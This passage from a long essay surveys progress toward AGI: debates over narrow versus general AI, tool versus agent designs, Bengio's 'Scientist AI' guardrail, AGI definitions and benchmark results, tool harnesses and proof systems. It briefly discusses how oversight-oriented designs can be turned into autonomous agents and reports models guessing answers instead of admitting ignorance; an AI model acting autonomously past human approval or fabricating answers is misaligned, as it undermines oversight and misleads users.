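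Tomasik also cites the economist Robin Hanson, who worked in AI for nine years and never saw the choice between reasonable overall designs make a huge difference. In Hanson's experience, getting many details right mattered more. If that is generally true, stitching might be a long series of small improvements, and experience with narrow systems would be good preparation for it.

Minsky had defended imperfect programs on similar grounds. In a passage that The New York Review of Books quotes in its review of one of Dreyfus's books, he suggests that researchers might need experience with working intelligent systems, even ones built from ad hoc mechanisms, before they could design more economical ones. The computer scientist Terry Winograd compared AI in 1977 to alchemy because researchers were mixing things together without a good theory, but he added that alchemists had supplied much of the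 data from which chemistry later grew. Alchemists never made gold with their methods, so a project can contribute to a science without leading to its own goal.

The engineer Wei Dai gave a less hopeful version of this thought in *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress* (2012). AI researchers often reassured themselves that their own work had no chance of producing a dangerous superintelligence. Dai replied that people need time to work out how to build a superintelligence that shares their values, so any work that shortens that time without helping to solve the problem is harmful, even if the work itself is safe.

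Dai applied the point to Watson. Someone had suggested that Watson might one day be smarter than people in most fields and still be harmless, because it would not rapidly improve itself. Dai thought the technical progress needed for this would inevitably help people build self-improving AI.

"Inevitably" is too strong, because the size of the spillover depends on how IBM improved Watson. IBM might have extended it to law, medicine and tax by paying people to write new scoring programs for each, as it had for the quiz. Very little of that work would have helped anyone build AGI. If IBM had instead found a much better way for machines to learn from text, nearly every AI developer could have used it. So if Voss is right that narrow projects mostly produce shortcuts, Dai has less to worry about. Watson never met Dai's condition of being superhuman in many fields, and its methods spread very little.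 Language models come much closer, and almost every part of AI now uses their methods.

The argument also has no obvious stopping point. A commenter under Dai's post asked whether statistics, speech recognition and self-driving cars counted as AI progress. The respondent conceded that there was no natural place to draw the line and that the argument extended even to computer hardware. This does not refute Dai, since faster chips may bring AGI forward. But because the argument covers so much, people cannot use it to choose what to work on without some estimate of how large each contribution is.

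### Have language models delayed AGI?

François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, thinks the work on language models has slowed progress towards AGI. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024, he said that OpenAI had set back this progress by "probably like 5-10 years", because its example led the top companies to stop publishing their best research and because excitement about language models drew money and people away from everything else. He called language models an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI. He also said that progress was faster in 2015 or 2016, when by his estimate a thousandth as many people worked on AI, because they explored more directions.

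The complaint about secrecy could be correct even if language models are the right path, because researchers who cannot read each other's results waste time repeating them. The complaint about diverted resources is correct only if language models lead away from AGI and the money and talent would otherwise have gone to something better. Much of the money came into AI because language models worked, so alternative approaches may have a smaller share of a far larger total.

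The same podcast contains a small example of progress on language models bringing money to alternative approaches. Mike Knoop, a software entrepreneur, said that a 2022 paper on getting language models to reason step by step had shocked him into leaving his executive job to work on AI. He had come across Chollet's puzzles during the pandemic but set them aside. His new work led him back to them, and he helped launch a prize fund of over a million dollars for new ways of solving them.

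Chollet's test for his view was ARC. Each puzzle in its first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Most people find the puzzles easy, but GPT-4o got only 5%, while programs that tried huge numbers of possible rules had reached as much as 50% years earlier. *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* attributes this to such models memorising procedures, then fetching and applying them. They have plenty of knowledge, but a new problem requires combining it in a new way. When the podcast's host asked whether models would soon master ARC as they had mastered other tests, Chollet called it an empirical question.

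Six months later, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the test's cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase" and said o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model had (quoted in Willison, 2024). OpenAI had trained o3 on the puzzles' public training set, but the test used different puzzles.

Chollet kept part of his earlier view. He wrote in the abstract of his talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025) that large-scale pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, "has plateaued on true generalization". This is consistent with the success of o3, which depended on further training in reasoning. The 2026 ARC Prize competition also gives some support to his view of what was missing. Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that four teams passed 85% on the second, harder version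 of the puzzles and that the best score rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. Faisal credits symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, which means letting a system adjust itself to the puzzle in front of it, both of which Chollet had recommended in 2024.

Chollet's estimate of a five-to-ten-year delay has held up less well. OpenAI built o3 on a language model, and o3's successors now do well on the games ARC Prize designed to expose their weaknesses. The alternative Chollet described in 2024 would also use a large store of learned building blocks, which he said language models already contain, and would search more deeply for ways to combine them. Nobody can rule out that another approach would have reached the same point sooner. But if the full delay had already happened by late 2024, another approach with the same resources could have matched the systems of that time by 2019 at the latest,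 and Chollet did not identify one that could.

Yann LeCun has acted on a similar view. Dina reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) that he considers language models a dead end and left Meta to develop world models at a new company, AMI. A world model predicts how a situation will change, including as a result of its own actions. LeCun repeated the argument in Seoul in October 2026, the Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He said that the next breakthrough would not come from language models, because they do well at programming and mathematics, which involve predictable sequences, but most of the physical world is far less predictable. He added that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours, yet no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere a person can.

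The comparison identifies a real difference in how much practice people and machines need, but it leaves out the years in which the teenager has already learned to see, move and anticipate what other people will do. "Predictable sequences" is also a poor description of recent mathematics. The month after LeCun spoke, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, adds that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Predictability may matter less than the fact that a computer can check each step of a proof, which is rarely possible for decisions in the physical world.

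Even if LeCun is right that AGI needs world models, language models may not delay it. A system that writes good code and suggests useful experiments could help researchers develop world models, even if the finished AGI contained no language model. That help could outweigh even a large diversion of effort from other approaches. People in the industry take this possibility seriously. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many were alarmed in November by the Riemann proof and by a report on AI speeding up AI research.

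Richard Sutton, who co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from experience, takes a position between the two extremes. He says in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. This figure is only an impression. If it is about right, the work on language models has been useful, but the field may still be putting too much effort into one part of the problem.

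### What the success of language models shows

GPT-3's basic training task was extremely narrow: predicting the next piece of text. Because people write about almost everything, getting better at that task meant learning something about almost every subject. Training GPT-3 did not require a theory of general intelligence, which Voss thought a team would need to find the right design.

This is hard to reconcile with Dreyfus's claim that there was no reason to think AI was making progress. It does not support the idea that every narrow success counts as progress, because nobody built GPT-3 by widening a chess program or joining expert systems together. Stitching narrow systems together, as Tomasik described, was not the main route either, although developers now connect language models to many specialised tools. His claim that narrow and general intelligence differ in degree has held up better.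 Predicting the next word looks at least as unintelligent, when examined closely, as any technique in his machine-learning textbooks, yet training models to do it produced much of the breadth that earlier programs lacked.

Language models do not yet meet demanding definitions of AGI, so the first-step argument applies to them too. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games do not settle whether it meets OpenAI's definition of AGI, which concerns economically valuable work. OpenAI had not published a result for Astra on GDPval, the company's test of professional tasks. Lasting learning or physical skill could still require something very different.

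However, the argument is weaker than it was in the 1960s. It depends on people not knowing whether the remaining problems resemble the solved ones, and there is now some evidence about that. Critics thought language models would lack several abilities, including common sense and adapting to new puzzles, and developers have since made large gains on both by extending the same methods. This is a reason to expect that some of the remaining gaps, though not necessarily all, will close in the same way.

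### Can narrow AI advance without advancing AGI?

Someone who wants the benefits of AI but fears AGI might try to work only on narrow systems. How far this avoids advancing AGI depends on what they improve. Better chips and training methods help almost everyone in AI, while a carefully measured collection of protein structures mostly helps people who study proteins. AlphaFold needed such a collection, but it also used attention, which had already proved useful in language models. In that respect, AlphaFold benefited more from general methods than it contributed to them, although its success may also have attracted money and talent to AI. A funder could therefore reduce the spillover into general AI, but not eliminate it, by favouring specialised data and applications over general methods.

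Another approach is to limit what the AI does, while allowing it to know about any subject. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. He distinguished tools from agents and used Google Maps as his example of a tool. It calculates and displays a good route, and the driver decides whether to follow it. A far more powerful tool could work out which action would best achieve some aim, explain its reasoning and list alternatives, but leave people to act. An agent would carry out the action itself. Karnofsky thought tools could provide much of the benefit of advanced AI with much less danger. Eric Drexler later made a related proposal for many separate AI services.

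Commenters under Dai's post argued over the same distinction. One considered engineering ability separate from the will to act in the world, and said that people with a superb engineering tool would be as powerful as an AI built on it. Another replied that the tool and its user should count as one system. If the user's intelligence limits that system, it will lose to the same tool controlled by something smarter; otherwise, the tool is really making the decisions. This reply overlooks that checking a plan can be much easier than inventing one. A mathematician can use a computer to verify a proof that no person could have found. But checking a business strategy or a military plan may be nearly as hard as devising it, in which case the reply is much stronger.

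The essayist Gwern Branwen answered Karnofsky in 2016 in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, with an economic argument and a technical one. The economic argument is that people are slow, so a company that waits for a person to approve each step will lose business to one that does not. The technical argument is that agents should become more capable, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use their computing time, and can learn from the results. The history of language models supports Gwern on the direction of development. The first chatbots were much like Karnofsky's tools, and within a few years companies had trained their successors to browse the web, run code and work for hours without approval. Karnofsky was right that useful tools could come first, but users and developers soon wanted systems that could act as well as advise.

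Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and his colleagues revived the idea in 2025 under the name "Scientist AI". Their system would have one part that proposes theories to explain observations and another that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would express uncertainty as probabilities, so the system would not commit to one theory when several fit the evidence. The developers would train it to explain the world, not to pursue goals or please its users. One proposed use is as a guardrail that estimates the probability that an AI agent's planned action would cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high.

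A successful Scientist AI would not be narrow in subject, and it might understand most fields as well as people do, or better. Bengio's proposal is therefore a way to make very capable AI safer, and it offers little to anyone who hopes to avoid building such AI. It also faces Dai's problem. An accurate model of the world is among the most useful things an agent could have. A developer could turn the question-answerer into an agent by writing a short program that repeatedly asks it which action would best achieve a goal and then carries out the answer. The system's design alone cannot prevent this, so prevention would require controlling who can use the system and what they connect to it.

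## What do current systems still lack?

To measure what AI lacks, researchers need a list of what general intelligence includes. They have drawn up several, and the same model can seem to have nearly everything on one list but only about half of what is on another.

### Levels and scores

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), the Google DeepMind paper behind the grid described earlier, defines five grades of performance. An Emerging system is as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A Competent system reaches at least the median of skilled adults, an Expert one the 90th percentile, and a Virtuoso one the 99th, while a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. The grades can apply to a single task or to a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They depend on what a system can do, not on how it works, and the paper treats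 autonomy separately. According to the summary *AGI Defined*, the DeepMind group considered the large models of 2023 to be "emerging AGI", the lowest general grade.

The best models of late 2026 are above that grade on many tasks, but it is hard to say which grade they have reached overall. They can prove theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove, yet they still sometimes miscount the mugs in a picture. Giving them a single grade requires a rule for how many such weaknesses a Competent AGI may have. Some models have probably reached Competent AGI if it only requires being good at most non-physical tasks, but they probably haven't if those tasks must include learning a job over several months.

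*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, scores ten abilities separately. The list comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of human test results by looking for tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each ability is worth ten points, and 100 points means matching a well-educated adult on all of them. Most abilities divide into smaller ones. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, gives four points for working out hidden patterns, two each for deduction and for understanding what other people believe, and one each for planning and for adapting to unexplained rules. Anyone can grade a model by hand, using the best tests available at the time. The scores in October 2025 were:

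| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

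The zeros for storing memories mean that neither model could, for example, recall the name of someone the user had introduced the day before. In August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only these two models. In April 2026 Todd judged in *Do we already have AGI?* that newer models working as agents would score higher than GPT-5 overall, especially on memory. An agent can write notes and read them later. Hendrycks and his co-authors might not give full marks for that, because they regard such workarounds as "capability contortions", in which a model uses one strength to hide a weakness. Two careful graders could therefore give the same model quite different scores.

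A total can also hide a severe weakness. Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge this, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) tries to correct it by replacing the plain average with a family of averages. Each one raises the ten scores to a power p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root. When p is 1, this is the plain average, and GPT-5 gets 57%. Smaller values of p penalise uneven scores more heavily. When p is one half, GPT-5 gets about 49%, and as p approaches zero, so does its score, because it scored zero on one of the ten abilities.

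Some penalty for being unable to form new memories is reasonable, but it should not be extreme. Henry Molaison could form almost no new memories after brain surgery in 1953, yet he could still hold a conversation and do crosswords. He was severely disabled, but few people would say he lacked general intelligence.

### Having a skill and acquiring one

François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data or build it in by hand. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system turns its starting knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it was not prepared for. If two people play chess equally well but one needed a year of practice and the other needed ten, the first is the more efficient learner.

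The ARC-AGI-3 games measure experience by the number of actions a player takes. When ARC Prize (2026) released the games in March, people could solve all of them and the leading AI systems scored 0.26%. By November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Many smaller models are still far behind. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the second version of ARC's puzzles but only 2.55% on the games.

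ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more exploration than people, even once it could finish the games. But it reports that GPT-6 Astra took an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the median person who completed the level. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the people were beginners too, each with a single attempt at a game they had never seen.

This is strong evidence that AI can learn some new skills as efficiently as a person, but the comparison counts only experience gained inside the game. Astra had already trained on more text and practice problems than anybody could get through in a lifetime. People also arrive with years of experience, often including video games. Chollet's measure would account for both kinds of preparation, but that is difficult when companies keep the details of training secret. ARC Prize had said from the start that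 a perfect score would not prove AGI.

### Memory and learning on the job

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, criticizes the habit of using "long-context" and "long-term memory" almost interchangeably. A model's context is the text it can take into account at once. A model with a long context might read several books in one session and remember none of them in the next. Developers therefore add external memory, usually by letting the model keep notes or search records of earlier sessions.

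*DyadMem* (2026) tests how well models remember what happened while they worked with a user. When the testers gave 20 models exactly the right notes, the models answered between 78.7% and 96.3% of questions correctly. When the models had to write, update and find the notes themselves, the 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download, averaged 47.7%, and the four proprietary ones averaged 57.4%. Much of the problem was in writing the notes, where the open-weight models recorded only 15.1% of what the test's designers thought they should. But the best performer, Kimi K3, scored 74.9% after recording only 18.6%, so much of the missing material was probably not needed to answer the questions.

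Notes work well for facts, such as a client's dislike of long memos. They are less useful for skills that people learn through practice and find hard to put into words. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest adding a module that keeps adjusting the model's internal values as it works. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) considered this kind of learning the only remaining gap that needed a breakthrough, perhaps on the scale of the first reasoning models. They expected ordinary engineering to close the others. Khoja also co-wrote the definition.

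The best evidence that this gap is closing comes from models that use their own notes. Astra reached 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with only its own notes to rely on, about half a year after leading systems had scored almost nothing. Even so, remembering how one game works is much easier than learning a job over several years.

### Reliability

Kelly and colleagues designed *Humanity's First Exam* to identify models that can do a task but do not do it every time. They grouped the questions into 136 families of four similar questions and asked each question six times. From the answers, they estimated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 out of 16.

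This measure is severe. Suppose a model gives 24 answers to one family of questions, and one answer to one question is wrong. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six answers to that question, and only five of them leave out the wrong one, so the model's score for the whole family falls to 33%. The five best models still scored between 80.5% and 92.4% overall, though one weaker model scored 18.6%.

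The best models' mistakes seem to be concentrated in a minority of the families. About 3% of their single answers were wrong. If these errors were independent, a model would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time (0.97^16), but the five models averaged 86%. Concentrated errors are better for users than random ones, as long as users can find out which questions cause trouble.

People also get some of these questions wrong. Human testers, limited to pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, answered the original question in each family correctly 90.8% of the time, which is lower than the five best models scored on a single try. The comparison isn't quite fair to either side. Kelly and colleagues kept a family only if at least three of four people had solved its original question, and they kept only questions that some AI model had got wrong. Each person also answered a question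 only once, so nobody knows how people would do on the stricter measure.

Every question selected had been answered incorrectly by at least one of seven models available by July 2026, and by November the best models got nearly all of them right on a single try. This is some evidence of progress, but the seven included small, fast models, so part of the difference comes from comparing weak models with strong ones.

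### Guessing when ignorant

A language model that does not know a fact often invents a plausible one, which researchers call hallucination. *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 zero out of four points for avoiding this. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures hallucination with AA-Omniscience, a set of questions from many technical fields. The test adds points for correct answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and gives zero for declining to answer.

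Artificial Analysis's "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses instead of admitting ignorance, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A model with a 59% rate that answered 80 of 100 questions correctly would guess on about 12 of the other 20, so about 12% of its 100 responses would be wrong answers, not 59%.

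Argon's 4% rate is the strongest evidence that developers can close this gap. But a model could reach zero by declining every question, so a low rate is impressive only if the model also answers many questions correctly. The differences between companies suggest that much of the problem comes from how they train their models and what they reward.

### Sight and physical action

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, although only 58% of the questions included a picture. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with seeing than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a larger test of human-like vision, has 2,876 items covering 21 groups of visual abilities, including counting, telling colours apart, tracing lines and recognising mirror images.

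Khoja and Hiscott compared an earlier generation of models to a person who sees a picture for a fraction of a second, long enough to recognise what is in it but not to count anything. They also reported that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when given the problems as written descriptions. Those models could often do the reasoning once they knew what was in the picture. On SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, while people average 88.9%. This is good evidence that the gap with people is closing, though ordinary models still scored close to chance when judging whether events in a video were physically possible.

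Neither DeepMind's levels nor the Hendrycks definition requires physical skill, so a system could count as AGI under either without being able to perform physical tasks. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues that robotics is held back mainly by how poorly AI learns. People can do useful work by remotely controlling existing robots after very little training, so the hardware must be adequate for many jobs. But AI learns less efficiently than people do, so developers have to collect data from a thousand homes to teach a robot to fold laundry.

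Robots have improved since then. Google DeepMind reports in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, though a production line is far more orderly than a kitchen. General-purpose language models are less dependable at controlling robots. Artificial Analysis tested them on a simulated humanoid for *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at ten tasks.

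### Long projects

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, it paid skilled people to attempt software tasks and used the geometric mean time of the successful attempts as each task's length. It then gave the tasks to AI models and fitted a curve to the results. The curve gives a model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t as 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). The time horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

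GPT-2 had a time horizon of two seconds in 2019, and o3 had one of nearly two hours in 2025. METR originally found that horizons doubled about every seven months, or a little more than tripled each year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's revised estimates from early 2026, put the recent pace at about tenfold a year.

These figures can make a model seem more capable unaided than it is. In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the task length at which the model succeeded 80% of the time was only 1 hour and 3 minutes. The curve behind these estimates implies about 14 minutes for 90% success. The 14.5-hour estimate was also very uncertain, ranging from 6 to 98 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. A horizon is also based on the time a person would need for a task, so it does not mean that the model can work steadily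 for that long.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 77 long command-line tasks in 13 fields. Many runs kept making progress but never fully passed, and the final hour of unsuccessful runs accounted for a large share of the total cost. Partial progress may be valuable to a person who can finish the job, but it is worth much less to someone who expects a finished product.

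The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real commercial work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed, including animations, architectural designs and video games. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's version as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. Much of the work requires good visual judgement, so the low score partly reflects the weakness in perception. The agents are also more than a year old, and the best systems of late 2026 would probably score higher.

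The strongest evidence that models are getting better at long projects comes from software, especially the 500,000-line translation mentioned earlier. The existing program defined what the new version had to do, so the work was much easier to check. Most commercial projects are less clearly specified, and open-ended AI research is harder still.

### Goertzel's four tests

In 2011 Ben Goertzel suggested four tests of human-level AI: holding an hour-long conversation, getting through third grade in a robot body, earning an online degree, and carrying out a self-directed scientific project. He chose them years before chatbots became popular, so he could not have designed them around the strengths or weaknesses of today's models.

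Models pass the conversation test if it only requires an hour of sensible talk. A stricter version would require that the other person couldn't tell they were talking to a machine. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had judges chat by text with a person and a model at the same time for five minutes. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a human character. An hour would give them much longer to notice something odd, so this result doesn't settle whether models would pass the stricter version.

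The best models could probably complete an online degree, at least in subjects studied through reading, essays and written exams. They could use notes to carry what they need from one course to the next. A university would have to let an AI enrol before anyone could confirm this, and group projects or practical work might still cause problems.

AI systems have met the scientific part of the research test more clearly than the self-directed part. Genewein and colleagues list hundreds of mathematical manuscripts generated in one batch, faster ways to multiply matrices, and a tournament of hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs. These systems did far more than calculate for a scientist, but people generally chose the goal and arranged the work. In a fully self-directed project, the AI would also have to decide which question was worth pursuing and abandon it if it turned out to be a bad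 one.

No AI system has come close to completing third grade in a robot body. The written work would be easy for a language model, apart from some of the pictures. But the robot would also have to do things that most eight-year-olds can do, such as use scissors, find its way around the school, join in games and remember in May what its classmates told it in October.

### Does training skills one by one show a missing core?

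Patel argues that models' inability to learn on the job is a more fundamental problem than the test scores suggest. AI companies pay an industry to build practice environments in which models learn to navigate a web browser or make a financial model in Excel. People do not have to rehearse with every program they might use. Patel reasons that all this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't.

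He quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares the practice to the era of expert systems. Companies are again paying specialists to write down what they know, now as questions and worked examples instead of rules. Millidge takes this as a sign that the models lack "the critical core of learning" that an AGI must have.

Patel illustrates the problem with a conversation between an AI researcher and a biologist. The biologist had been checking whether each dot on a set of slides was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher said AI could easily learn to classify such images. Patel agrees but thinks this misses the point, because somebody would have to build a new training process for that laboratory's slides and another for the next small task, while a human assistant could learn both from a few corrections.

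The argument from companies' behaviour is weaker than this example. A company might expect models to learn on the job in three years and still want one that can use Excel now, because customers will pay for it in the meantime. Training a common skill once is also cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but replies that most jobs depend on skills specific to one company. That is a good reason to doubt that today's training will produce a complete replacement for an office worker, but we can't infer from it how long the missing kind of learning will take to develop.

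Some people who expect AGI soon argue that companies only need to train AI to do AI research, since millions of copies of an automated researcher could discover how to make machines learn efficiently from experience. Patel finds this very implausible, because a researcher without a child's ability to learn would have to solve a problem people have worked on for most of a century. He adds that a company with this plan would not need to teach its models to make PowerPoint slides.

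A commenter on Patel's essay answers that the automated researcher could write code and help interpret experiments while people continued to direct the work, so it would not have to solve the problem alone. If the solution would otherwise take another 5 to 15 years, this help might cut that to one to three. The commenter also suggests that AI systems could make up for learning slowly as individuals by learning as a large group. Tens of thousands of copies could gather experience in different workplaces, identify the skills they lacked, create training for those skills and update the shared model. The group might need a thousand times as much data as a person and still learn a new job sooner. The commenter admits that this would not work for something like winning a war, because the copies could not each gain experience in a different war.

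Mathematical results from 2026 weaken Patel's objection to the automated researcher. Models that retain little from one month to the next have proved theorems that people had failed to prove for decades, so an AI may not need to learn like a child to discover how a machine could. But most mathematicians can check an idea without running an experiment. To test a new way of learning, researchers have to train models with it, and they cannot be sure that a model will keep improving over months of work without running it that long.

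## Can narrow systems serve as parts of a general one?

An AI system can have an ability that its central model lacks. For example, language models make mistakes in long multiplication, but a model connected to a calculator can use that instead. Developers now also connect models to search engines, programming languages and proof checkers, so narrow systems are already parts of much broader ones. It is harder to establish whether the narrow systems make the whole more general or only more accurate.

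### How a language model uses a tool

A language model only produces text, so it needs a program around it, called the harness, to run a calculator. Before the model starts, the harness adds a description of each available tool to the model's text. In *OpenVLHarness* (2026), a study of tools for models that work with pictures, the simplest descriptions give little more than the tool's name and the names and types of its inputs. If a user asks for 7,391 × 8,264, the model writes a call in an agreed format, naming the calculator and the two numbers. The harness recognises the format, pauses the model, runs the calculator and adds the result, 61,079,224, to the text. The model then continues writing and can use the number as if the user had supplied it.

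Other tools work the same way. In a document search, the model sends a query and gets back passages, so it can use facts that were not in its training data. With code, the model writes a program and gets back its output or an error message. This is much more flexible than a calculator, because the model can write a new tool whenever it needs one. Lean, the proof language, either accepts a proof or returns the errors and the statements that still need proving.

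A tool can also return the right information in a form that is hard for the model to use, such as fifty pages of text when it needs one date. *OpenVLHarness* therefore condenses each tool's output before the model reads it. It also labels every image, so the model can find an object in a photograph with one tool, enlarge it with another, read the writing on it with a third, and search for the words. In *RIFT* (2026), which tests how well agents reconstruct interactive simulations, a harness with structured tools and frequent checks raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 39.71 to 43.82.

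### A proposer and a checker

Some of the most successful combinations pair a neural network that suggests steps with a program that applies strict rules. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry. Its deduction engine applies fixed rules of geometry until it proves the theorem or runs out of new conclusions. Many proofs require an extra point or line that is not in the problem, which the engine cannot add. A language model therefore suggests one, and the engine runs again. For instance, to prove that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, the model can add the midpoint of the base. This splits the triangle into two with matching sides, and the engine can then finish the proof.

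Trinh and colleagues tested several combinations on 30 Olympiad geometry problems. The engine solved 14 alone, 15 when GPT-4 suggested additions to the diagrams, and 18 with hand-written rules of thumb. GPT-4 alone solved none. AlphaGeometry, which paired the engine with a language model trained only on geometry, solved 25. That model learned from about 100 million proofs that the engine had generated from random diagrams. Although GPT-4 was trained on far more subjects, it helped the engine less than the geometry-only model did. AlphaGeometry was excellent at one kind of geometry but could do nothing else.

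AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, is broader because it works in Lean, which can express most of mathematics. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. A neural network receives from Lean what is known and what remains to be proved. It generates several possible next steps as text and estimates how much work is left. Lean tries each step and rejects invalid ones, while each valid step produces a new situation that goes back to the network. A search program spends most of its time on the situations that look most promising.

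Suppose the task is to prove that there is always a prime larger than n. One useful step is to let p be the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of all the whole numbers up to n. Lean adds p to the known objects, and AlphaProof still has to show that p is larger than n. During training, AlphaProof loses a point for every step, which encourages short proofs.

AlphaProof's network first learned to predict code and mathematical text, then imitated about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. Most of its skill came from trial and error on about 80 million formal problems, which a version of Google's Gemini had translated from about a million problems written in ordinary language. A mistranslated problem was still useful, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove whatever the translation stated.

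At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Each of AlphaProof's solutions took two or three days of practice on variants of the problem, much more time than the contestants had. People translated the problems into Lean. Some problems required finding an answer, such as a formula, before proving it. For these, Gemini used Python to suggest hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones.

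General language models can now propose proofs themselves. In *AutoformBench*, Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026) gave nine of them 341 theorems from advanced mathematical texts, along with ordinary written proofs to translate into Lean. GPT-6 Astra completed 281 on a budget of $200 per theorem. In 73% of these, it introduced new definitions because Lean's library lacked some of the theory it needed. AlphaProof had worked within a fixed library, and Hubert and colleagues considered theory building a particularly difficult next step. However, Astra was mostly translating existing theory, which is easier than inventing new theory. Anthropic also paired a model with a proof checker to produce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applies a similar method to algorithms, with automatic tests as the checker.

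In *Evaluating revolutions in artificial intelligence from a human perspective*, a chapter for the OECD, the computer scientist Kenneth Forbus observes that strict reasoning programs can follow much longer chains of reasoning than people can, but that the most impressive programs start only after somebody has formulated the problem. At Amazon, for example, engineers write a formal description of a computing system, and a checker then finds bugs that may appear only after more than 30 events in a particular order. Language models can now do much of the formulating, but Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what a mathematician intended. Arnal and colleagues had experts write the statements and used a separate program to confirm that no model had made a theorem trivial by redefining its terms.

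### Drexler's AI services

Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that a large collection of AI services could do everything people expect of AGI without any single general agent. A service is a system that performs some kind of task, such as translating text or designing an engine. Some services would develop new ones. They would interpret a customer's request, suggest designs, build and test a system, monitor it in use and upgrade it. Drexler concludes that a broad, well-integrated collection that can keep extending itself "in itself constitutes general artificial intelligence".

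He pictures all possible tasks as a floor, with similar tasks close together and each service as a tile. A broad service covers a large area, and a gap represents tasks that no service can yet do. To find the right service, the system could describe tasks and services as lists of numbers and choose the service closest to the task, much as online shops match customers with products. A task that falls into a gap would go to a slower service that trains a new system for it. If that failed, an even slower service that uses more resources would do AI research to find a method that worked.

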